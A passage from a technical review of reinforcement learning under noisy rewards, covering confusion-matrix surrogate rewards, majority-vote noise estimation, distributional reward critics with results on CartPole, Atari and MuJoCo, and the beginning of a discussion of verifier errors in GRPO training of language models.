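where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. Compared with perfect rewards, noise raises this number by a factor of 1/det(C)², which is 2.04 for the corridor sensor and 100 when J is 0.1.

The proof supports a slightly different formula, with the larger of M²/det(C)² and 1/(1 − γ)² in place of 1/det(C)². The first term comes from the randomness of the surrogate rewards and the second from the random moves between states, and the larger one determines how many queries are necessary. With two levels and γ = 0.9, the second term is 100, and the first exceeds it only when J is below 0.2. For a mildly noisy sensor, the reward noise therefore adds nothing to this bound.

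Most of this drawback comes from the noise itself, and a better correction could not avoid it. With two reward levels, the surrogate is the raw reading in different units. Dividing by J stretches the random scatter and the difference between good and bad outcomes by the same factor, so the correction neither adds nor destroys information.

Gajane and colleagues prove a matching lower limit for bandit problems, which have a single state and a fixed set of options. Suppose one option succeeds 60% of the time and another 50%. With perfect feedback, any algorithm that performs well on all such problems must try the worse option at least about 49 × ln(n) times in n rounds, when n is large. Through the corridor sensor, the success rates appear to be 52% and 45%, and the minimum rises to about 102 × ln(n), which is 2.08 times as many and close to 1/J² = 2.04. Two of their algorithms reach the minimum.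 In their privacy application, the flip rate can be chosen. At a standard privacy setting (ε = 1 in differential privacy), the system receives the true reaction 73% of the time, J is 0.46, and 1/J² is about 4.7.

Van Rooyen and Williamson show that known noise in labels slows learning only by a constant factor, so the error still shrinks in proportion to 1/√n with n examples. Their lower limit on the number of examples needed is weaker than the one for bandits. It shows that learning needs at least 1/|J| times as many noisy examples as clean ones, while the corrected method may need 1/J² times as many.

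### Correcting only part of the way

To limit the variance, Wang and colleagues suggest a blend of the two rewards:

blended reward = (1 − w) × observed reward + w × surrogate reward

The blend keeps a fraction 1 − w of the original bias. With w = 0.5, the corridor sensor's readings become −0.07 and 1.14, which average 0.05 for ordinary moves and 0.9 for docking. Shuttling is then worth 0.5, less than the 0.9 for docking, so the robot docks. Any w above one sixth is enough to make it dock in this example.

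With two reward levels, the blend reduces variance only by shrinking the reward scale, which has much the same effect as a smaller step size. With three or more levels, it trades bias for lower variance. In the example where a reading of 2 becomes 5, half correction makes it 3.5. The best outcome then averages 1.4, still above the middling outcome's 1, and its variance falls from 6 to 2.9.

The paper defines the weight η in two opposite ways. In the main text η multiplies the raw reward, but in the algorithm it multiplies the surrogate. The experiments follow the algorithm, so their setting of η = 1 means full correction.

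### What the convergence theorem assumes

Wang and colleagues prove that Q-learning with surrogate rewards converges, with probability 1, to the correct table of returns for the true rewards. The proof follows the error in each table entry, Q(s, a) − Q*(s, a), where Q* is the correct table. An update moves this error a fraction α of the way towards

r̂ + γ maxᵦ Q(s′, b) − Q*(s, a)

where r̂ is the surrogate. Because r̂ equals the true reward on average, the reward cancels against the one inside Q*(s, a). What remains is, on average, no larger than γ times the biggest error anywhere in the table. The errors therefore keep shrinking, while the decreasing step sizes average out the extra randomness. The argument uses these conditions:

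- There are finitely many states, actions and reward levels.
- The agent keeps trying every action in every state, and the step sizes shrink as plain Q-learning requires.
- The discount factor γ is below 1.
- The confusion matrix has an inverse, and the agent knows the matrix exactly.
- Each error is a fresh draw whose probability depends only on the true reward, and not on the state, the action or earlier errors.

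The true reward itself may be random. The theorem applies only when the values are stored in a table, not when a neural network approximates them. Even ordinary Q-learning can diverge with a neural network.

The last condition is the hardest to meet outside a simulation, because a matrix that is correct on average can still be wrong in every state. In the sunlit corridor, the overall FPR was 0.5 when half of the undocked moves ended in A. With no false negatives, J is also 0.5, so the surrogates are 1 for a reading of 1 and −1 for a reading of 0. They average 0 over all undocked moves, which is the correct value. But a robot that keeps bumping the wall in A earns 1 every time, for a return of 10, the same as without the correction.

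Separate matrices solve the problem if they are known and have inverses. Gajane and colleagues allow a different error function for each option. Suppose the sensors read 1 in 45% of tries for each of two options, but the first option uses the corridor sensor and the second uses one with an FPR of 0.3 and an FNR of 0.2. The true success rates are (0.45 − 0.1)/0.7 = 50% and (0.45 − 0.3)/0.5 = 30%. Wang and colleagues extend their theorem to one matrix per state, and the amount of data needed is set by the state whose matrix has the determinant closest to zero. In the sunlit room, the sensor reads 1 whatever the robot does, so the determinant is zero and no surrogate can recover the true reward from the readings.

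## Estimating the confusion matrix from the agent's own experience

Designers who did not add the noise rarely know its error rates. They could estimate them by checking a sample of outcomes by hand, but Wang and colleagues estimate the confusion matrix from the noisy rewards alone, while the agent trains. When an agent takes the same action in the same state many times, it receives many readings of the same true reward, and those that disagree with the majority are probably errors.

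### Voting on the true reward

The method adds these steps to an ordinary algorithm such as Q-learning:

1. Assume at first that the sensor is perfect, so that the estimated matrix has 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere.
2. After each move, store the observed reward in a list for that state and action.
3. Once the lists hold enough readings, treat the most frequent reading in each list as the true reward for that state and action. Break ties at random.
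4. To fill in c(j, k), take all the lists whose presumed true reward is Rⱼ and compute the share of their readings that equal Rₖ.
5. Invert the estimated matrix to get the surrogate rewards, and update the agent with them.
6. Keep collecting readings and repeat the vote.

The corridor robot has four state-action pairs. Suppose its sensor, which has an FPR of 0.1 and an FNR of 0.2, gives ten readings for each:

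| State and action | Readings of 0 | Readings of 1 | Presumed true reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, left | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| A, right | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| B, left | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| B, right (docking) | 3 | 7 | 1 |

The three pairs with a presumed reward of 0 have 30 readings in total, and 4 of those readings are 1, so the estimated FPR is 0.133. The docking pair has 10 readings, and 3 of them are 0, so the estimated FNR is 0.3. J is therefore 0.567, and the surrogate rewards are −0.235 for a reading of 0 and 1.529 for a reading of 1.

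Both estimated rates are too high, but they are accurate enough here for the robot to choose docking. Under the sensor's real error rates, these surrogate rewards average −0.06 for ordinary moves and 1.18 for docking, and at γ = 0.9 shuttling has a value of −0.59.

The matrix is useful when there are many state-action pairs, because the correction for a pair that the agent has visited only once or twice then uses readings from all the others. In a corridor with four pairs, the agent could skip the matrix and train on the presumed rewards, which would have no variance.

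The lists have a maximum length, so old readings drop out and the estimate can adapt when the sensor changes. Wang and colleagues tested this in a five-state task where only the fifth state has a true reward of 1. They changed the two error rates three times in 70,000 steps, keeping both between 0.1 and 0.3, and the estimated matrix adjusted after each change.

### When the vote finds the right answer

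The agent has to revisit its state-action pairs, because a pair with only one reading can't show any disagreement and so counts as evidence that the sensor is perfect. If the sensor flips each of the two reward values 30% of the time, the expected estimate of the flip rate is 0% with one reading per pair, 21% with three and 29% with ten. The paper's short version of the algorithm waits until every pair has enough readings, but the full version checks only the total number of readings, so rarely visited pairs can pull the estimate down.

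The true level also has to be the most frequent reading. With two levels, both error rates must be below one half, which is stricter than requiring J to be positive. A sensor with an FPR of 0.1 and an FNR of 0.7 has J = 0.2, and designers who knew those rates could correct its readings. But the sensor would read 0 for docking seven times out of ten, so the vote would label every move in the corridor as bad. With three or more levels, the true level can win the vote with less than half of the readings.

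Pooling the lists makes sense only if the same confusion matrix applies in every state. Otherwise the estimate is an average that may be wrong for every state, and where a state always gives the same wrong reading, the vote accepts it as the true reward. Wang and colleagues suggest estimating a separate matrix for each state, but then only the actions in that state contribute readings. In room B, each error rate would come from a single pair.

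Finally, the true reward for each state and action has to be fixed. Suppose the sensor reads 1 on 80% of docking attempts and on 10% of other moves. The faulty sensor would produce these readings if the true rewards were fixed at 1 for docking and 0 for other moves. A perfect sensor would produce them too if the true rewards were random and equalled 1 at those rates. No number of readings can separate the two explanations, because both predict the same frequencies. The best behaviour depends on which is true, because the robot is right never to dock if the sensor is perfect.

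The same ambiguity affects noisy labels. *Learning Noise Transition Matrix from Only Noisy Labels via Total Variation Regularization* (2021) calls it partial identifiability and resolves it by looking for the "cleanest" true labels, attributing as much of the randomness as possible to the noise. In the corridor, any FPR from 0 to 0.1 combined with any FNR from 0 to 0.2 fits the frequencies. If we assume the true rewards are fixed, we get the highest rate in each range.

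### What repeated readings contain beyond the majority

When the true rewards are fixed, repeated readings contain more information than a vote uses. *InstanT* (2023) gives a theorem that three noisy labels per example are necessary and sufficient to identify the matrix if it has full rank. *Towards the Identifiability in Noisy Label Learning* (2023) says it is unclear whether this still holds when two annotators have the same matrix. That doubt applies to one sensor reading the same reward three times, because all three readings have the same matrix.

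With two reward levels, the agent can estimate a shared confusion matrix by taking three readings of each of many pairs and calculating the share of pairs that gave zero, one, two or three readings of 1. These four shares add up to 1, so they supply three independent numbers, enough to solve for the FPR, the FNR and the share of pairs that are truly good. The only other assumption needed is that J is positive, because the readings don't show which group of pairs is the good one.

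Such a method could therefore handle the sensor with an FNR of 0.7. After 100 readings per pair, bad moves would have about 10 readings of 1 and good moves about 30. The two groups would be easy to tell apart, even though a majority vote would give 0 for both.

Such methods go back to Dawid and Skene (1979). *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* shows how to estimate each observer's error rates in patients' records when nobody knows the patient's true response. The algorithm alternates between using the current error rates to calculate how probable each true response is and recalculating the error rates, with each recorded response weighted by those probabilities. Dawid and Skene call this a "slow but sure" way to find the rates that best explain the data.

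In the reward version, a state-action pair takes the place of a patient, and repeated readings from one sensor take the place of several observers. Wang and colleagues acknowledge the connection, but their vote is a cruder version that treats each presumed reward as certain. The difference matters when the readings are nearly evenly split. Suppose the sensor reads 1 five times and 0 five times for a new pair in the corridor. The vote is tied. If one pair in four is truly good, Dawid and Skene's calculation with the error rates estimated above gives an 87% chance that the new pair is good, because this sensor misses real arrivals more often than it gives false alarms.

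### CartPole and Pendulum

Wang and colleagues tested estimated matrices on CartPole with five algorithms. Q-learning and SARSA are closely related, the cross-entropy method (CEM) searches over policies directly, and DQN and dueling DQN store the values in a neural network. They divided the states into 80 groups for the vote, trained for 10,000 steps and used full correction. The highest possible score is 200 steps with the pole upright. Their learning curves cover ten random seeds, but the estimated-rate scores below appear to come from three. The noise weight controls how often rewards are wrong.

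| Noise weight | Reward | Q-learning | CEM | SARSA | DQN | Dueling DQN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | Raw | 170.0 | 98.1 | 165.2 | 187.2 | 187.8 |
| | Known rates | 165.8 | 108.9 | 173.6 | 200.0 | 181.4 |
| | Estimated rates | 181.9 | 99.3 | 171.5 | 200.0 | 185.6 |
| 0.3 | Raw | 134.9 | 28.8 | 144.4 | 173.4 | 168.6 |
| | Known rates | 149.3 | 85.9 | 152.4 | 175.3 | 198.7 |
| | Estimated rates | 161.1 | 82.2 | 159.6 | 186.7 | 200.0 |
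| 0.7 | Raw | 56.6 | 19.2 | 12.6 | 17.2 | 11.8 |
| | Known rates | 177.6 | 87.1 | 151.4 | 185.8 | 195.2 |
| | Estimated rates | 172.1 | 83.0 | 174.4 | 189.3 | 191.3 |

The estimated correction beats raw rewards in 14 of the 15 comparisons, although most of the margins at 0.1 are small. CartPole is an easy test for the vote because every state and action has the same true reward of +1, so grouping states crudely does no harm.

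At weights of 0.1 and 0.3, the best policy is the same with or without correction, so the gains probably come from faster learning. A later comparison by Wang, Guo and colleagues supports this. They ran a variant of DQN on CartPole with ten seeds and four error rates from 0.1 to 0.4. Surrogate rewards led to a higher final score than raw rewards only at 0.3 (192.2 against 177.1). But at every rate they led to fewer episodes within the fixed 10,000 steps (for example, 126 against 163 at 0.4), which means the pole stayed up longer during training.

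In Pendulum, the agent swings a pendulum up and holds it upright. The true reward varies continuously between about −16.3 and 0, so scores closer to 0 are better. Wang and colleagues divided the rewards into 17 levels and the states into 16,000 groups. They trained DDPG and NAF, two algorithms for continuous actions, for 150,000 steps.

| Noise weight | Algorithm | Raw | Known rates | Estimated rates |
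| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | DDPG | −1.03 | −0.87 | −0.90 |
| | NAF | −4.48 | −0.89 | −1.13 |
| 0.3 | DDPG | −1.23 | −1.03 | −1.05 |
| | NAF | −4.52 | −1.15 | −1.36 |
| 0.7 | DDPG | −8.76 | −1.09 | not reported |
| | NAF | −7.35 | −2.26 | not reported |

Estimated rates do slightly worse than known ones in all four cases where both are available, and better than raw rewards in all four.

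### Can a vote work when 70% of readings are wrong?

The paper's appendix defines the noise weight ω through

C = (1 − ω)I + ωN

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves every reward intact, and N is one of three noise matrices. In symmetric noise, N swaps the highest level with the lowest, the second highest with the second lowest, and so on. With two levels, the flip rate is then exactly ω. In "rand-one" noise, N turns each level into one other level chosen at random. In "rand-all" noise, N spreads the errors over all levels in random proportions.

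The vote can still pick the true level under rand-all noise in Pendulum, even at a weight of 0.7, because the true level keeps at least 30% of its readings while a typical wrong level gets about 0.7/17, or 4%. Under symmetric and rand-one noise, a single wrong level can get 70% of the readings, and the vote then picks that level.

For CartPole with 70% of rewards flipped, the procedure as published should fail completely. Nearly every well-visited pair would get a presumed reward of −1, so the estimated matrix would show true rewards of −1 being misread as +1 in 30% of cases. If the row for +1, which has almost no data, stays at its starting values, the surrogate rewards are 1 for a reading of +1 and −1.86 for a reading of −1. The average surrogate reward per step is then 0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 1.86 = −1, so the agent would do best to drop the pole at once.

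Random actions keep the pole up for about 20 steps, so the raw scores of 11.8 to 17.2 for SARSA and the two neural-network methods suggest that most readings were −1. Yet the estimated-rate scores are as good as the known-rate ones, and Wang and colleagues report that their estimates converged quickly for error rates from 0.1 to 0.9. With two reward levels, at most half the readings can disagree with the majority, so the published procedure can't produce an estimate above 0.5. The paper doesn't explain this discrepancy. The code may have used extra information, such as the fact that CartPole's true reward is always +1, but then the estimate would not come from noisy rewards alone. The scores at 0.7 are therefore weak evidence for the majority vote, while those at 0.1 and 0.3 are consistent with the published method.

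This problem doesn't arise when the noise rates are known, because the inverse matrix corrects for the noise even when most readings are reversed. In the Atari game Pong, the reward is 1 for winning a point and −1 for losing one, and symmetric noise swaps the two. Agents trained on surrogate rewards built from the known matrix still played well at noise weights from 0.6 to 0.9.

### Adding averaging, and the exploration conjecture

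Wang and colleagues also combined their correction with a simple form of reward averaging, using the mean over a sequence of 100 readings. They ran each CartPole setting with three seeds. These are the average scores over the five algorithms:

| Noise weight | Raw | Averaging only | Estimated correction only | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 161.7 | 162.0 | 167.7 | 168.5 |
| 0.3 | 130.0 | 138.9 | 157.8 | 158.0 |
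| 0.7 | 23.5 | 26.1 | 162.0 | 166.2 |

At a weight of 0.7, averaging alone barely helps, as expected when the average reading is itself wrong. Adding averaging to the correction makes almost no difference at the two lower weights. At 0.7 it adds about four points, but the estimation itself is unexplained in that setting.

Some agents learned faster from surrogate rewards than from the true ones. Wang and colleagues conjecture that adding noise and then removing its bias leaves extra randomness, which makes the agent explore more. They suggest this may also explain why estimated matrices sometimes did better than known ones.

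Neither observation is strong evidence for the conjecture. In the CartPole scores, estimated rates beat known rates 8 times, lost 6 times and tied once, which is about what chance would produce if the two were equally good. In the later ten-seed comparison, true rewards led to higher final scores and fewer episodes than surrogate rewards at every error rate. That study did find that its own method, the peer reward, led to faster learning than true rewards. Wang, Guo and colleagues suggest that the reason may be exploration, a more convenient reward scale, or that CartPole's official reward is an imperfect guide to good play. Researchers could isolate the effect of exploration by adding zero-mean noise to the true rewards, with the same variance as the surrogates, but neither paper reports such a test.

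### Atari games

The largest experiments used PPO on Atari games, with 50 million training steps for most games and three runs per setting. The paper's headline results are gains of 84.6% and 80.8% over raw rewards, at noise weights of 0.1 and 0.3, with estimated error rates. They come from these average scores on five selected games:

| Noise weight | Reward | Alien | Carnival | Phoenix | Ms. Pac-Man | Seaquest |
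| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | Raw | 1,835 | 1,239 | 4,609 | 1,709 | 849 |
| | Known rates | 1,737 | 3,967 | 7,586 | 2,547 | 1,611 |
| | Estimated rates | 2,844 | 5,515 | 5,669 | 2,295 | 2,334 |
| 0.3 | Raw | 538 | 920 | 2,600 | 1,110 | 409 |
| | Known rates | 1,669 | 4,220 | 4,172 | 1,470 | 728 |
| | Estimated rates | 1,543 | 4,094 | 2,589 | 1,591 | 262 |
| 0.7 | Raw | 495 | 380 | 127 | 492 | 0 |
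| | Known rates | 1,806 | 4,089 | 4,970 | 1,448 | 493 |
| | Estimated rates | 1,618 | 4,529 | 2,792 | 1,917 | 329 |

Each headline figure compares the sum of the five scores with and without correction, so games with big point gains dominate. The gain calculated from the scores in the table is 82.2% at a weight of 0.1, slightly less than the published 84.6%, and matches the published 80.8% at 0.3. Carnival accounts for about half of the total gain at 0.1 and 70% of it at 0.3. Without Carnival, the gains are 46% and 29%.

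At a noise rate of 0.3, the estimated correction failed to beat raw rewards on two games. It scored nearly the same on Phoenix (2,589 against 2,600) and 36% lower on Seaquest. Correcting with the known rates improved both scores in the same setting, so the problem is more likely the estimates than the correction itself. With only three runs per setting, though, some of these differences may be due to chance.

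The vote is also less reliable in Atari because game screens rarely repeat exactly, so most lists would contain only one reading. Wang and colleagues therefore treated each batch of 32 adjacent frames as one state. They kept the readings for only the latest 1,000 of these states and re-estimated the matrix every 100 steps.

This grouping breaks the assumption of a fixed true reward. If the player scores once in 32 frames, even a perfect sensor reads 1 once and 0 the other 31 times. The vote then assigns 0 to the whole batch and counts the real point as a false positive, which gives an estimated FPR of 3%. A batch gets a presumed reward of 1 only if 1 is its most common reading, and true rewards rarely produce that result in a game where most frames earn nothing. The readings therefore provide little usable evidence about the FNR. This does limited harm when the rewards are 0 and 1, because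 the surrogate is (observed reward − FPR)/J and a wrong FNR changes only its scale.

Wang, Guo and colleagues, two of whom helped develop the original method, later wrote that the estimation can be inefficient when there are very many states and actions, and that its errors can accumulate during learning. They also derived an upper limit on the resulting error in the estimated average reward, in which any error in the estimated rates is divided by the estimated J.

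## Estimating noise in continuous rewards

A majority vote requires several readings of the same move, which are almost never available for a walking robot. Chen and colleagues replace the vote with a neural network that, like the reward network of Romoff and colleagues, pools readings from similar moves. But it predicts the most likely reading after each move instead of the average one, so it can remove bias as well as scatter.

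### Noise that shifts a reward between intervals

An ordinary confusion matrix needs a finite list of reward levels, while a reward such as walking speed can take any value in a range. Chen and colleagues therefore define a *generalised confusion matrix*, which produces an observed reward in four steps:

1. Cut the range of possible rewards into n intervals of equal width ℓ, numbered from 0.
2. Find the interval y that contains the true reward r.
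3. Draw an observed interval ỹ, using the probabilities in row y of the matrix.
4. Shift the reward by the distance between the two intervals, so that the observed reward is r + ℓ(ỹ − y).

The reward keeps its position within the interval. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 10 and there are five intervals of width 2. A move with a true reward of 7.3 falls in interval 3, which runs from 6 to 8, and row 3 of the matrix might give these readings:

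| Observed interval | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probability | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| Observed reward | 1.3 | 3.3 | 5.3 | 7.3 | 9.3 |

The average reading is 5.3. If another move has a true reward of 5.5 and the sensor always reads it correctly, an agent that learns from averages will prefer the worse move.

Real noise need not change rewards in steps of ℓ, but a generalised matrix can approximate any noise that stays within the reward range, with an error of at most one interval width.

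### Moving a reading to the likeliest interval

The *distributional reward critic* (DRC) is a classifier. It takes the state, action and next state, and gives a probability for each interval. It trains on the observed intervals while the agent learns. To correct a reading, the method picks the interval ŷ with the highest probability and computes

corrected reward = observed reward + ℓ(ŷ − ỹ)

In the example, a well-trained classifier gives interval 3 the highest probability. A reading of 1.3 becomes 1.3 + 2 × (3 − 0) = 7.3, and a reading of 9.3 becomes 9.3 + 2 × (3 − 4) = 7.3. Substituting the noise model into the formula shows why both come out the same:

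corrected reward = r + ℓ(ỹ − y) + ℓ(ŷ − ỹ) = r + ℓ(ŷ − y)

The observed interval cancels out, so every reading of a move leads to the same corrected reward, whereas surrogate rewards vary from one reading to the next. The corrected reward is exactly right if the classifier has picked the true interval.

### Why the order of the intervals matters

The usual loss for training a classifier is cross-entropy, which for each reading is −log of the probability the classifier gave to the observed interval. It ignores the order of the intervals, so it penalizes an error of four intervals no more than an error of one.

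This causes problems in HalfCheetah and Reacher, where every episode runs to the step limit and good rewards are very rare at first. Chen and colleagues suggest that the classifier then learns to always predict the most common interval. When the robot does make a good move, the correction reduces its reward to the usual low level.

Their remedy, *ordinal cross-entropy*, multiplies the loss for each reading by

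1 + |ŷ − ỹ| / (n − 1)

With five intervals, the weight is 1 if the prediction matches the reading and 2 if they are at opposite ends of the range. A rare reading far from the prediction therefore has more influence. These are DRC's average scores over 12 noise settings:

| Loss | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Walker2d | Reacher |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary cross-entropy | 2,199 | 852 | 1,748 | −12.2 |
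| Ordinal cross-entropy | 2,678 | 2,127 | 2,059 | −7.8 |

Ordinal weights weaken a guarantee from an earlier version of the work. *The Distributional Reward Critic Architecture for Perturbed-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Zhu and Perrault, 2024) proves that DRC with ordinary cross-entropy recovers the true rewards exactly if it has unlimited readings, a flexible enough network and the right intervals, and if the true interval is always the most likely reading. The proof relies on the classifier's probabilities approaching the real frequencies, but with ordinal weights they approach the frequencies multiplied by the weights.

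In the example, interval 0 has a weight of 1.75 when the classifier predicts interval 3, so it counts as 0.30 × 1.75 = 0.525, just under the 0.55 for interval 3. If 40% of the sensor's readings fell in interval 0 and 45% in interval 3, interval 0 would count as 0.70 and the prediction would switch to interval 0. The weights would then favour interval 3, and the prediction would keep switching between the two. This switching can't happen if the true interval is more than twice as likely as any other.

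### Finding the number of intervals

DRC must be given the correct reward range and number of intervals. In the example, the noise has five intervals of width 2, but suppose DRC uses four of width 2.5. The true reward of 7.3 lies between 5 and 7.5, and the classifier correctly predicts that this interval is the most likely. An observed reward of 1.3 is two intervals lower, so DRC changes it to 1.3 + 2 × 2.5 = 6.3. Similarly, it changes 3.3 to 5.8. More data won't remove these errors, because the noise shifts rewards by multiples of 2 and DRC corrects them by multiples of 2.5.

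Ten intervals of width 1 would work if the real intervals have width 2, since each real interval would contain exactly two of them. In a Hopper test with nine real intervals, DRC scored highest when the number of intervals it used was a multiple of nine. However, finer intervals leave fewer readings in each and make overfitting more likely, so the best choice is the real number of intervals.

The *general distributional reward critic* (GDRC) estimates this number by training several classifiers with different numbers of intervals and comparing their losses. With ordinary cross-entropy, the lowest loss a classifier can reach is the entropy of the readings, a measure of how unpredictable they are. Using too few intervals merges different readings and makes them easier to predict. Using more than the real number only adds empty intervals. For the move in the example, the lowest possible losses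 are:

| Intervals | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lowest loss | 0.647 | 0.824 | 0.967 | 1.139 | 1.139 | 1.139 |

The loss stops rising at five. Chen and colleagues found the same pattern with ordinal cross-entropy, in simulations and in Hopper, although the measured loss fluctuates after it levels off.

The selection rule only roughly locates that point. In each round of training, it goes through the classifiers from fewest intervals to most and votes for the last one before the increases in loss start growing again. Older votes count for less, and the classifier with the most votes corrects the rewards. For the table above, the increases are 0.18, 0.14 and 0.17, so the rule would vote for four intervals, which is one too few. In training, the losses are averages over many moves with different rows of the matrix, which should make the curve smoother.

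GDRC also estimates the reward range from the 1st and 99th percentiles of the observed rewards in the latest 20 rounds. It has to discard older rewards because early training produces so many low ones. On HalfCheetah without noise, GDRC scored 2,698 with this window and 1,668 when it kept every reward.

### Results with shifted intervals

The main experiments used PPO on the four MuJoCo tasks, with 50 seeds and two million steps per run. Rewards were divided into 6, 10 or 16 intervals, and the noise moved 10%, 30%, 50% or 70% of them to other intervals at random, giving 48 settings across the four tasks. The baselines were plain PPO, the reward network of Romoff and colleagues, and the surrogate rewards of Wang and colleagues. The surrogate rewards used the true confusion matrix because estimating it was not practical with such complex states and actions.

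DRC had the best score, or came within 5% of it, in 44 of the 48 settings. The best baseline, the reward network, did so in 11. GDRC, which receives no information about the noise, also managed 44 when compared with plain PPO and the reward network. The reward network beat it in the other four, three of which had only 10% noise. These are the scores that Chen and colleagues report for ten intervals:

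| Noise | Method | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Walker2d | Reacher |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | Plain PPO | 2,710 | 2,522 | 2,030 | −17.0 |
| | Reward network | 2,707 | 2,625 | 2,311 | −22.6 |
| | Surrogates, known matrix | 2,645 | 2,196 | 1,935 | −16.1 |
| | DRC | 2,629 | 2,739 | 1,997 | −5.1 |
| | GDRC | 2,843 | 2,528 | 2,097 | −8.2 |
| 70% | Plain PPO | 1,448 | 102 | 1,011 | −73.8 |
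| | Reward network | 1,380 | 150 | 1,051 | −126.0 |
| | Surrogates, known matrix | 2,338 | 134 | 409 | −27.1 |
| | DRC | 2,714 | 1,373 | 1,960 | −11.8 |
| | GDRC | 2,438 | 1,618 | 1,849 | −40.0 |

At 10% noise the correction matters little outside Reacher. At 70% it makes a large difference on every task.

Hopper and Walker2d are easier tests than HalfCheetah and Reacher. In the 2024 experiments, PPO reached 1,090 on Hopper with completely random rewards, compared with 1,844 with true ones. Random rewards from that range are positive on average, so the robot still learns to stay upright and prolong the episode. In HalfCheetah and Reacher, where the episode length is fixed, the agent learned nothing useful from completely random rewards.

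DRC's performance also depends heavily on the number of intervals. With 70% noise on HalfCheetah, it scored 2,250 with 16 intervals, 1,373 with ten and −3 with six. Chen and colleagues explain that errors spread less evenly across fewer intervals. With six, one wrong interval can easily receive more than the 30% of readings that stay in the true one, and the classifier then moves every reading to the wrong interval.

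The results on Pendulum, with 17 intervals, show a similar limit. At 70% noise, DRC scored −149 and GDRC −178, compared with −291 for surrogates computed from the known matrix and −323 for the uncorrected algorithm. At 90% noise, when only a tenth of the readings stay in their true interval, DRC fell to −438. On CartPole, which has only two reward levels, DRC beat every baseline at noise levels from 10% to 40%.

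### Other noise, and no noise

Chen and colleagues also tested GDRC on the kinds of noise that Romoff and colleagues had used, with 20 seeds. They added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 to 2, or replaced 10% to 40% of rewards with random numbers, drawn either from −1 to 1 or from the task's full reward range. Averaged over noise levels, GDRC was best or within 5% of the best in 10 of 12 combinations of task and noise type, compared with 7 each for the reward network and plain PPO. One of GDRC's two weaker results may be a reporting error. Its score on HalfCheetah with replacements from −1 to 1 is 2,332 in the main table, but the scores in the appendix average 2,784, which would have been the best result.

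GDRC's advantage was clearest when rewards were replaced with values from the full range. At a 40% noise rate, it scored 2,627 on HalfCheetah and −8.7 on Reacher, compared with 2,219 and −55.8 for the reward network.

Gaussian noise adds no bias for a correction to remove, and *On Training in Imagination* (2026) proves that the updates of REINFORCE, a basic policy-learning algorithm, remain correct on average under such noise. Interval corrections also work less well on this noise, because it changes a reward's position within its interval. If Gaussian noise changes a true reward of 7.3 to 8.1, the five-interval correction lowers it to 6.1, which is further from the true reward.

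Without noise, the three methods were close on most tasks:

| Method | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Walker2d | Reacher |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain PPO | 2,123 | 2,621 | 2,222 | −4.9 |
| Reward network | 2,689 | 2,736 | 2,237 | −5.5 |
| GDRC | 2,754 | 2,698 | 2,129 | −4.9 |

Plain PPO unexpectedly scored higher on Hopper with 10% noise (about 2,700) than with none (2,123). Chen and colleagues, like Wang and colleagues, suspect that noise helps the agent explore, and *Exploration by Random Reward Perturbation* (2025) adds noise to rewards for that purpose. The reward network and GDRC did well on Hopper without added noise, though errors in their predictions could have helped the agent explore in a similar way.

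The extra computation is modest. A training run took 34 minutes with GDRC and 26 with plain PPO.

### What the classifier gains and what it assumes

A single global matrix gives a reading the same surrogate wherever it occurs, whereas the classifier also uses the move. If similar moves usually earn about 7, it can identify a reading of 1.3 as an error, even if the robot has never made that exact move. Chen and colleagues suggest this is one reason DRC beat surrogates built from the true matrix. Another possible reason is that the surrogate method's scores depend strongly on a scaling setting, which they could not tune for each task.

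The noise model still assumes that the error probabilities depend only on the true reward. The correction can work even when this is not strictly true, because the classifier learns separate probabilities for each move. The matrix of error probabilities could differ between states, as long as the true interval was the most likely reading in every state. In the sunlit room, though, the classifier treats the constant reading of 1 as the true reward, just as the vote does.

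Like the vote, this method requires a move's true reward to be fixed. Suppose the sensor is perfect and a move earns 9 with probability 0.3 and 1 otherwise, for an average of 3.4. The lowest interval is the most likely, so the method changes every 9 to 1, and the agent will prefer another move that always earns 2.

Other methods avoid some of these assumptions. *Noise Distribution Decomposition based Multi-Agent Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2023) models the noisy reward shared by a team of agents as a mixture of Gaussian distributions, without using intervals. *ADG* (2025) is for agents that learn from a fixed dataset. It restores corrupted records with a diffusion model, the type of network used in many image generators.

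Reward-robust reinforcement learning assumes that the true reward lies within a set distance of a base reward and looks for the policy with the best worst-case return, without trying to recover the true reward. *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Summa and colleagues, 2026) makes the search for the worst case easier by treating rewards as equivalent if they differ only by a change that keeps the ranking of all policies. For example, if two actions lead from the same state to the same next state, only the difference between their rewards matters. This approach doesn't need the true interval to be the most likely reading, but someone has to choose the distance. To allow for a 7.3 that is read as 1.3, the distance would have to cover six points of a ten-point range, which leaves very little information about which move is better.

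## How random verifier errors affect language-model training

A developer can train a language model on the verifier's uncorrected marks and hope that the errors average out over many thousands of answers. Whether they do depends on how the training algorithm turns marks into updates. The most common algorithm for this kind of training is GRPO (group relative policy optimization), introduced in 2024.

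### From marks to updates

GRPO uses the form of the group-relative advantage that divides by the standard deviation:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

The larger an answer's advantage, positive or negative, the more the update changes its probability. PPO needs a critic to estimate the expected reward, but GRPO uses the group average. Like PPO, GRPO uses clipping to limit how far one update can change the probability of any word.

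Suppose a model gives eight answers to a question, four right and four wrong. A perfect verifier gives four rewards of 1 and four of 0, so the average and the standard deviation are both 0.5. Now suppose the verifier rejects one right answer and accepts one wrong one. Four answers still pass, so the average and standard deviation stay the same, but two answers have the wrong advantage:

| | Right answers | Wrong answers | Gap between the averages |
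| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perfect verifier | +1, +1, +1, +1 | −1, −1, −1, −1 | 2 |
| Two errors | +1, +1, +1, −1 | −1, −1, −1, +1 | 1 |

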